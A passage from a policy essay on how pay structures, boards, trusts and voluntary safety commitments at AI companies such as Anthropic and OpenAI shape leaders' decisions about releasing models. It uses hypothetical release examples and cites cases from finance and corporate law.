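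Much inside debt also does not behave like debt. *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* (2014) examined the retirement pay of thousands of executives and found that more than a third of them had all of it invested in their company's shares. The median executive received everything within three years of leaving, and more than 20% did so in the year they left. Payment came faster at riskier companies, where creditors would most want executives' money to stay at risk.

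Suppose the board in the release example exchanged the leader's $10 billion of shares for a $10 billion claim that ranks equally with the victims' claims. After a catastrophe the leader would recover 5.5 cents on the dollar, like the other claimants, so the early release would carry an expected loss of about $95 million. That is slightly less than the $110 million the leader would expect to lose as a shareholder, but the leader would hold back because the launch would no longer bring a $1 billion gain. If the leader kept more than about 10% of the money in shares, the early release would be profitable for the leader again, even without any discounting. Debt-like pay works here only by removing nearly all of the leader's upside, and with it much of the financial reason to build anything useful.

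### Forfeiture before the catastrophe

In a contract, the board and the leader can choose their own trigger, which the accounting rules do not allow for. They could agree to cancel the leader's whole stake after a near miss, or after an outside examiner finds that the company skipped its tests. Either event would come within months of the release, so the leader would hardly discount the loss.

| Terms on the leader's $11 billion stake (all figures hypothetical) | Leader's expected loss | Leader's choice |
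|---|---|---|
| Free to sell after release | None | Release |
| Ten-year ban on selling | $110 million | Release |
| Cancelled after a near miss (5% chance) | $550 million | Release |
| Cancelled after a near miss (10% chance) | $1.1 billion | Hold back |
| Cancelled for skipping tests (50% chance of detection) | $5.5 billion | Hold back |

The 5% near miss costs the leader as much here as under Weil's punitive damages, but doesn't bankrupt the company. An accident that cost the company only $1 billion could still cost the leader everything, and other shareholders would keep their money.

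A founder might not sign such an agreement. Boards can attach conditions to pay they haven't yet handed over, but most of a founder's wealth is in shares the founder already owns. If Anthropic's board could cancel the Amodeis' 2026 grants after a near miss, and those grants were worth about $505 million each, as they potentially are, a 5% chance of a near miss would give each of them an expected loss of about $25 million. A release that raised the share price by 10% would bring each of them more than $2 billion.

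Forfeiture also gives leaders a very strong reason to hide near misses or to dispute whether one has occurred. A leader who has forfeited the whole stake has no deferred pay left to lose if the next release goes wrong, so the board would do better to cancel the stake in steps, or to replace the leader when it cancels all of it.

### Why targets pull effort away

Boards could pay for safety directly instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified the main difficulty with this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a manager splits their time between a task the company can measure and one it cannot, and finds both equally tiring. If the company pays only for the measured task, the manager earns more by moving time to it, and so neglects the other. To get both done, the company has to reward both equally. If it cannot reward the unmeasured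 task, it may do better to pay a flat salary. Their standard example is a teacher whose bonus depends on test scores, and who therefore has less reason to encourage curiosity.

Some safety problems at AI companies are also easier to measure than others. A company can count how often a model gives forbidden answers in a test, but has no agreed measure of whether the model would deceive its developers. Leaders who received a bonus for the test score would move staff from work on deception to work on forbidden answers, and deception, the more dangerous problem, might get less attention than before.

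The offshore drilling company Transocean is an extreme example. In April 2010, an explosion on its Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and caused an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean scored safety by the rate and potential severity of its incidents, so it still called 2010 its best year ever for safety and paid its executives part of their safety bonus. After a public outcry, the executives promised the money to the victims' families. The measure may have helped prevent falls and crushed fingers, but it gave almost no weight to a single disaster.

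Bonuses for environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, which often include workplace safety, have the same weakness. In *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita found that more than half of the hundred leading American companies they examined tied chief executives' pay to such goals. The goals covered only a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups, and companies seldom published enough for outsiders to check the scoring. Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett later found that executives at large American companies almost always met their ESG targets but missed financial ones much more often. It seems more likely that boards set easy ESG targets than that executives take them unusually seriously.

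Microsoft has tried something closer to what an AI company would need. After Chinese hackers broke into US officials' email accounts through its systems in 2023, a government review board called its security culture inadequate. Microsoft then announced that one third of the individual-performance part of its senior leaders' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. Chief executive Satya Nadella also asked the company's board to reduce his cash bonus for the 2024 financial year, and it came to $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay that year still rose to $79 million, mostly in shares. In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software that a first patch had not fully closed, but nobody can tell from one failure whether the bonuses had made the company more or less secure.

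### What AI bonuses reward

In *AI in Incentive Plans*, Haggerty reviewed about 2,500 annual statements that American listed companies sent to shareholders in 2026 and found 58 that took AI into account in executives' pay. Only 12% of those had an explicit AI measure. Most rewarded adoption, new capabilities or the transformation of the business, though a few mentioned AI governance or rules for its use. One industrial company replaced the ESG part of its annual bonus with a measure of AI adoption, weighted at about 5%.

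At Salesforce, a business software company, half of a 2027 share option award depends on revenue from its AI and data products, according to Corporate Board Member. The other half depends on how many tasks its AI agents carry out for customers, and a harmful task adds as much to that count as a useful one.

The reported pay terms at the companies building the most advanced models are no more helpful. Musk's award at SpaceX has no reported goal for AI safety, and the Amodeis' restricted stock units reward staying at Anthropic. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, ties pay to security against hackers, which overlaps only partly with preventing a model from causing a catastrophe.

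A board could base an AI safety target on several measures, but a leader could meet each of them without making a model much safer.

| Possible target | How a leader could meet it cheaply |
|---|---|
| Fewer incidents | Report fewer of them |
| Better scores on safety tests | Train the model for those tests |
| More staff and computing power for safety | Relabel ordinary product work as safety work |
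| Few faults found by outside testers | Choose lenient testers or give them little time |
| All planned tests finished before release | Plan fewer tests |

The last target is the most promising if someone other than the leader writes the list of tests, because an examiner can check whether the company ran them. The board could require the leader to meet this target before receiving any bonus, rather than count it as one score among many that a good launch could outweigh.

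The larger obstacle is still the size of the bonus. Even one equal to Dario Amodei's whole $1.4 million salary would be only 0.14% of the leader's gain in the release example. Haggerty and Corporate Board Member both describe boards giving AI goals modest weights, and Noah Kaplan, a pay consultant quoted in Corporate Board Member, thinks most companies use these goals to signal that AI matters. A safety bonus could similarly signal that safety matters, and it might influence managers further down the company who own fewer shares.

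### When payment replaces conscience

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six centres introduced a small fine, and late arrivals there roughly doubled. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting could now regard lateness as a service they were paying for. Parents kept arriving late after the centres dropped the fine.

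Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found a similar effect with higher stakes. They asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby. About half said yes when nobody mentioned money. When the researchers asked again with an offer of yearly compensation, only about a quarter said yes.

In the release example, suppose that knowingly endangering the public would trouble the leader's conscience as much as losing $950 million. Together with the expected loss of $110 million, that outweighs the $1 billion gain, so the leader doesn't release the model. Now suppose the board adds a $10 million bonus for finishing the tests. If the bonus makes safety feel like one more target to trade off against the others, and this halves the leader's qualms, the total falls to $595 million, including the forgone bonus, and the leader releases the model.

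It is uncertain how far these findings apply to lab leaders. The parents and villagers were not being paid, whereas a lab leader already stands to earn a fortune from speed, so money may already have crowded out conscience before anyone offers a safety bonus. The amount of money also matters. Few parents would have been late if the fine had been a month's wages, and losing an $11 billion stake does not feel like paying a fee for a service. The risk of crowding out conscience is greatest with small bonuses, which are the kind companies actually use.

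### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The pay of staff who test models for dangers can also distort release decisions. Like everyone else at an AI company, they usually receive much of their pay in shares, which may fall if the company delays or cancels a model. If a warning cut the share price by 5%, an evaluator with $40 million in shares, roughly an average Anthropic employee's wealth when the company went public, would lose $2 million. One proposal is to pay the people responsible for judging risk entirely in cash.

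Some people see value in the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators own shares in the company. A warning is more convincing from someone who loses money by giving it, and colleagues may listen more readily to an evaluator who shares their fortunes than to one who seems to belong to a rival camp. One reply is that a company should act on the estimate itself, under rules set in advance, whether or not the evaluator loses money. A company without such rules might still pay more attention to a warning from someone who does. But owning shares also makes the evaluator less likely to give the warning at all.

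Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of shares would cost little compared with what the largest companies spend on computing, because few employees evaluate risk. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because chief executives and directors judge risk too, and many people contribute evidence. The company would also have to make evaluators sell the shares they already own, since someone who switches to cash but keeps $40 million of stock has the same conflict of interest as before.

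Two alternatives would keep some reward for good judgment. A company could pay evaluators a large prize when events proved them right, but that would exclude people who need a salary, and a warning that prevents a disaster may never be proved right. Or it could give them shares that pay out only if AI turns out to be safe and greatly beneficial, but someone would have to decide years later whether that condition had been met.

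A Cato Institute proposal would give government bank examiners bonuses tied to the value of the bank's debt and shares, instead of only a fixed salary. Challenging a bank can hurt examiners personally, and their salary stays the same either way, so they too often avoid confrontation. The proposal makes more sense for a bank than for an AI company. When a bank fails, its debt loses value and the public suffers much of the harm it was exposed to, so an examiner who protects the debt also protects taxpayers. In the release example, investors gain from a decision that leaves society worse off, and an evaluator whose bonus rose with their gains would learn to approve it.

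Holmström and Milgrom's theory supports paying evaluators a flat cash salary for the same reason that it discourages bonuses for test scores. An evaluator's most valuable work is looking for dangers that nobody has yet thought to measure, and a flat salary at least gives them no reason to neglect it. But a salary does not protect evaluators from a leader who can dismiss them or ignore their findings.

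## Boards, trusts and voting control

A leader can ignore evaluators who only give advice, but not people who decide whether the model is released. Mission guardians are directors or trustees with the power to put a company's mission before its investors' wishes. If they own no shares, an early launch earns them nothing. In the release example, guardians who cared only about society would compare the $50 billion gain with $74 billion of expected harm and make the company finish its tests. The company's inability to pay $10 trillion in damages and the leader's 15% discount rate would not affect their decision. But the guardians would have to learn of the release in time and be able and willing to stop it.

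### What a public benefit corporation requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so they must balance shareholders' returns, a stated public purpose and the interests of people they affect. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each deserves. At least every two years, each company must report to its shareholders on how it has pursued its public purpose, but it need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter requires this.

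*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review (2025), describes scholars' doubts that such a law can hold directors to account, because only shareholders can sue and the people directors might betray cannot. Some scholars also consider the legal form nearly redundant, because courts already give directors of ordinary companies much the same freedom to consider other people's interests.

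In the release example, the directors could lawfully finish the tests and give up $50 billion, or approve the release. Because the legal form permits caution but doesn't require it, the decision depends heavily on who chooses the directors. Shareholders can also turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary company if the board proposes it. Since 2020, Delaware has required only a simple majority of their votes for this, unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

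### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic gave a separate trust the power to elect a majority of its board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit properly at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far outside it. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its voting power comes from a special share, though it does not own the company in any ordinary sense.

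The company divided its shares into five classes when it went public.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | Yes | 49.9% of general votes, however many shares exist |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
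| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The general vote fills the other three seats, and the founders' share decides that vote. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to replace most of the board at once.

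Founder control can protect a company from investors who want quick profits. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies listed since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the founders of the most promising companies may have been able to demand more votes. In any case, extra votes do not change what a founder gains from speed. If the leader in the release example held 2% of the shares and most of the votes, the release would still bring the leader $1 billion, and fewer people could prevent it.

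The trustees are meant to supply the independent judgment. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. In October 2026 the other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the group looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Such trustees can recognise a capable director, but they would need help to judge whether a model's tests were adequate.

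The trustees also cannot block a release themselves. The filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they act mainly through the directors they choose. The company's safety policy gives the trust a say in some risky decisions, but that policy is voluntary.

The trust can lose even its majority by leaving a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. In the release example, the leader could have used that vote to approve the release.

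### Who can overrule the trust

Under the trust's original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the rules in 2023 as the company's outside lawyers, call this power a failsafe that protects shareholders. The majority required would rise over time, because a firm commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. The trustees could also change the trust's powers jointly with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors.

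Anthropic did not say how large this majority was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of the charter's terms, later put the general threshold for one of two routes at 75% of votes before November 2024 and 85% afterwards, when 75% applied only to the founders' voting shares. If 85% is right, shareholders with a little over 15% of the votes could have blocked that route.

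According to loops, by September 2026 the charter itself no longer let shareholders override the trust. It allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one, but only with the trust's consent and large majorities in several classes. loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was not public, contained a power to dissolve the trust.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' special shares would break ties on some corporate issues. The filing's cover describes each class's powers but does not state what majority is needed to override the trust, so the 85% figure from the earlier arrangement may no longer apply.

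The failsafe in the 2023 design protected shareholders in general, including outside investors. If Mowshowitz is right, founders and employees now control it. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but have no general vote, and the public cannot outvote the founders. Founders and employees understand the technology better than most investors do, and many may care about the mission, but they also have more to gain from a successful launch than almost anyone else.

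### OpenAI's board and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its directors had a duty to serve its charitable purpose, and usually only a nonprofit's directors or a state attorney general can sue to enforce such a duty. When OpenAI needed more money, it created for-profit subsidiaries and sold investors a share of the profits, capped at up to 100 times their investment. Employees also received equity. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation, and investors could not vote the directors out.

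In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. They probably had motives besides money, because many trusted Altman and the board had explained its decision poorly.

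The OpenAI crisis showed that employees can defeat a board that has the legal right to act. It is weaker evidence about how boards and trustees behave when a model is dangerous. WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and were not acting on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said on a podcast that trust and safety were connected, and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Even independent directors can block a release only if they know about it beforehand, and Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

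### What OpenAI's foundation kept

OpenAI restructured in October 2025 after negotiating with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation and dropped the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in the company.

The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the agreement requires those directors to consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can also halt the release of a model, even one that other rules would allow. In the release example, this committee could make the company finish the tests without dismissing the leader, which would avoid the kind of confrontation the board lost in 2023.

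However, the two boards had almost the same members when the agreement took effect. Seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The agreement required the foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year.

The foundation also has money at stake, although its directors cannot keep it. If it owned 26% of the company in the release example, the early release would add $13 billion to its charitable funds, against an expected loss of about $1.4 billion. Directors who want to spend that money on curing diseases may find the release hard to refuse. Anthropic's trustees do not face this temptation in the same form, because the trust's special share has no claim on profits. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, which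 should keep them from weighing the $13 billion, but "benefiting humanity" is broad enough that someone could argue the money serves it.

Elon Musk, an early donor who also owned a competing AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the nonprofit's mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. In May 2026 a jury found against him, which left the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers of the agreement. They could also loosen it, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify it in the event that the company's structure made it hard to list shares at a good price.

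That September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and reports that he is happy to meet the demands of safety and alignment as a private company. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives the new date. The delay spares OpenAI some pressure from public investors and puts off any conflict between the listing and the agreement. But employees and existing investors still own most of the company, and delaying the listing does not delay OpenAI's models. The announcement also came from Altman, so it is little evidence of whether the foundation would overrule him.

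### Guardians who do too little

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call companies' tendency to give up social aims under market pressure "amoral drift". Their explanation starts with a takeover. Suppose someone owns 100 shares in a clean company, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers $10 above the current price for each. If the shareholder would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution and the decision were theirs alone, they would refuse the extra $1,000. But if their shares have only a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, refusing is worth just five cents to them, so they sell. Other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who foresee this make the company dirtier and more profitable themselves, before a bidder can.

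Anthropic faces little threat of a takeover while its founders hold most of the general votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies a greater danger in "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits. An AI company cannot easily replace its best researchers or its source of computing power, so taking votes away from investors does little to protect the mission if superstakeholders also want faster growth. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, for example, had no votes but still got Altman back.

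Anthropic's contractual commitments create similar pressure. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of them fall due in the year after September 2026. Google, which supplies Anthropic and owns part of it, has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more if certain conditions are met. Zinner points out that such contracts do not prove that a supplier has pressed Anthropic to take risks. But a board that blocked a profitable model would still have to find the money to meet these commitments.

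Morley and colleagues give the founders' answer that safety and commercial success go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Guardians who care about revenue may therefore be serving the mission. The lawyers also gave the trustees some independence. Trustees choose their own successors and can request any information reasonably needed for their work, though the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. The founders' answer is a good reply to anyone who takes every commercial decision as a sign of drift. It does not help when safety and profit conflict, as they do in the release example, and those conflicts are the main reason a company needs guardians.

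Other companies under nonprofit control have a more encouraging record. Research cited in the Harvard Law Review chapter found that they are relatively profitable and apparently good for society. It also suggests that they resist short-term pressure better when the foundation's directors are separate from the company's managers. But the best-known examples may be easier cases. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, point out that the aims of the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk mostly match investors' interests, while the engineering company Bosch has a mission-led owner but no outside investors of the usual kind. Neither faces the severe conflict between mission and investors that an AI company's guardians might.

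### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter worry about guardians who use their power. Investors cannot replace them, and nobody can design a bonus for "benefiting humanity" because it cannot be measured. Such guardians may therefore both harm investors and defeat their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides created a board of independent directors who chose their own successors. The directors could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission, while Unilever controlled operations and finances. They settled disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, the directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because they thought sales there conflicted with its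 mission.

Customers boycotted Unilever, several American states sold its securities, and it lost billions of dollars of market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had tried to end those sales but made them harder to stop. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman's dismissal nearly destroyed the company, he returned to power, and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left.

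They think Anthropic's failsafe may explain why the company has avoided a similar crisis. But they accept that the failsafe also makes guardians more likely to do too little. They do not claim to know whether society would be better off without the fully protected guardians at OpenAI. Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.

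Two companies are very little evidence for a general rule, especially since one of the arrangements lasted two decades before it failed. In both cases, the guardians had too little authority to enforce their decisions. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a policy, but Unilever could arrange the sales without them. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but could not make anyone work for his replacement. A narrow power to halt one untested model is less exposed to this problem than a broad power over a company's politics or its choice of chief executive. Investors would still lose money when the guardians used this power, but they agreed to that when they bought shares in a company with such guardians.

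### What moves a guardian with no money at stake

Removing a guardian's financial gain from speed does not give them a strong personal reason to resist it. A guardian who blocks a release faces angry staff, public criticism and perhaps the loss of their seat within weeks. Approving it raises their chance of disgrace ten years later by one percentage point, and they can share any blame with colleagues.

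Suppose a guardian cares only about their own comfort and reputation. At a 3% discount rate, they would block the release in the hypothetical example only if the later disgrace would be at least 134 times as bad as the immediate quarrel. At 15%, it would have to be about 405 times as bad. The guardian's calculation has the same weaknesses as the leader's, because the disaster is just as distant and improbable. Existing law adds little incentive to block the release, since directors are unlikely to pay damages themselves.

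Trustees therefore have to be motivated mainly by conscience, along with pride in the role and concern for the people at risk. The Harvard Law Review chapter cites evidence that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners. According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to form such an attachment in one-year terms, though Zinner notes that they can renew those terms without limit. Frequent renewal also gives trustees a reason to get on with their colleagues. The existing trustees choose new ones after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. This does not give her a veto, but it lets management make its views known before a choice is final.

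A guardian with no financial stake can also be too cautious. Someone who gains nothing from a release and fears only blame might block it even if its benefits to users made it worthwhile for society. Giving guardians shares would correct this, but would also give them the same incentives as the leader. A flat fee rewards neither approving nor blocking a release, but choosing people who can tolerate criticism probably matters more than how the company pays them.

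### A board that could block the release

Suppose the company in the release example has a board like Anthropic's, with four directors chosen by a trust and three by the founders. If the founders' three directors vote to release the model early, all four of the trust's directors must vote against the release to block it. The table shows the chance that the trust's directors block the release if each decides independently, both for this board and for one where the trust chooses five of the seven directors.

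| Chance that each trust-elected director votes to block (all figures hypothetical) | Chance the board blocks with four such directors | Chance the board blocks with five |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 74% |
| 90% | 66% | 92% |
| 95% | 81% | 98% |

A majority of one is fragile because management has to persuade only one director to switch sides. Giving the trust one more seat makes more difference than raising the chance that each director holds firm from 80% to 90%. But directors discuss the decision before they vote, so a confident majority might be more likely to hold firm than these figures suggest, or one respected doubter might persuade the others to give way.

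The board would also have to withstand pressure from its own staff. The early release adds 10% to the company's value, so an employee with $40 million in shares loses $4 million if the directors insist on finishing the tests. If most employees threatened to join a competitor and release a similar, equally untested model there, the directors might give way even if they had no money at stake themselves, because blocking the release would ruin the company and leave the public in the same danger. The directors would be in a stronger position if they asked only for the missing tests and kept the chief executive, because employees have less reason to leave over a delay than over the dismissal of a leader they admire.

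At Anthropic, employees might not even need to threaten to leave. Mowshowitz concludes that they and the founders can overrule the trust. If so, people who would lose millions from a delayed release can also decide whether the trustees keep their power. An outside rule requiring the model to pass specified tests before release would take some of this pressure off the directors, because overruling them would no longer be enough to release it.

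## Safety commitments and outside checks

Directors who want to delay a launch have a stronger case if they can point to a rule that the company adopted before it planned the launch. Precommitment means adopting a rule now so that choosing differently later carries a penalty. AI companies have published rules of this kind since 2023. Whether a rule changes a leader's decision depends on who would notice a breach and what the leader would then lose.

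### The price of breaking a promise

The present-biased leader described earlier planned a safety test but skipped it in June, when its discomfort counted as 6 units and its later benefit as 4. An immediate penalty of more than 2 units would have reversed that decision. A penalty imposed a month later would count at half weight, so it would have to exceed 4 units. If anyone noticed only one skipped test in four, even an immediate penalty would have to exceed 8 units. In January, the leader would gladly accept any of these penalties, because they expect to run the test and avoid the penalty.

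The leader in the release example has no present bias and never wanted to wait, but might still promise to finish every test because the promise attracts careful staff and reassures customers. Once the company has those benefits, a leader who cares only about money will break the promise unless doing so costs more than the $1 billion gained from an early release.

Suppose the company loses value when the public learns that it skipped the tests. The leader's stake is worth $11 billion after the release, so a fall of about 9% in the company's value cancels the gain if the public is certain to learn of the breach.

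| Chance that the breach becomes public (all figures hypothetical) | Fall in the company's value that cancels the leader's gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 25% | 36% |
| 10% | 91% |

### Twelve policies and sixteen signatories

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to add stricter safeguards if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone make a biological weapon, and to pause if it could not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine policies had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve provided for updates. Companies need to update their rules as they learn more about the risks, but the same provision lets them relax a rule when it becomes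 burdensome.

There is some evidence on whether companies keep less demanding promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

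The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights from theft, and eleven scored zero.

A company that scores zero may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence, which is quite likely for security. A high score is also weak evidence of restraint, because none of the indicators measures whether a company gave up or delayed a launch. A more basic flaw, according to Wang and colleagues, is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments.

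In September 2026, six AI companies signed another voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Audits could reveal a breach, but a voluntary accord does not penalize the leader responsible. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine).

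California's SB 53 makes large developers follow their published safety plans, but Anthropic uses a separate document to comply with such laws. A breach of its voluntary policy is therefore not necessarily illegal.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic had described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed this language. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some of the stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

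Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that the danger thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that no single company could meet some of the strictest requirements. In the new policy, it adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

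The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI calls this a perverse incentive. Precommitments generally have this problem when the company itself decides whether a rule applies, because harsher consequences make it more tempting to decide that the rule does not apply yet.

But the old rules did change what Anthropic did. The company says they led it to develop better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and that it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This is the company's own account, and the precaution did not require it to give up a model.

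The pause commitment had exceptions from the start. The 2023 version made one for extreme emergencies, and the second version widened it to cover competitors that were about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, a critic says that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding more than a dozen times. If so, the company had the trust that a binding promise brings while remaining free to change the policy.

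For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks, and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its change. Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+.

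GovAI's researchers also disliked the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible warning to the world. A company that reports a high risk but justifies going ahead attracts much less attention. The researchers had already doubted that the company would pause, and they came to prefer honesty about its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. That is a fair defence of the new policy's candour, but it implies that the company would probably have broken the old promise when a pause was most needed.

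### Meeting the threshold in November

On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

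Acting on a forecast makes sense for a distant risk because test results confirm that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had missed such a change before. But outsiders can do little to check a forecast that the company does not publish.

Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. Anthropic's planned response includes security research, fuller records of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make a convincing case that their models are safe. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider pausing.

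Zinner found no separate announcement that Anthropic had met the threshold, and the company said it was still evaluating the implications. On 2 December, Anthropic's policy page still listed the July version as current. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

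Chief executive Dario Amodei then disclosed a training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). A delay sets the company back now, but the timing alone does not show that the threshold caused it. In his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also calls for laws to limit how fast AI improves itself.

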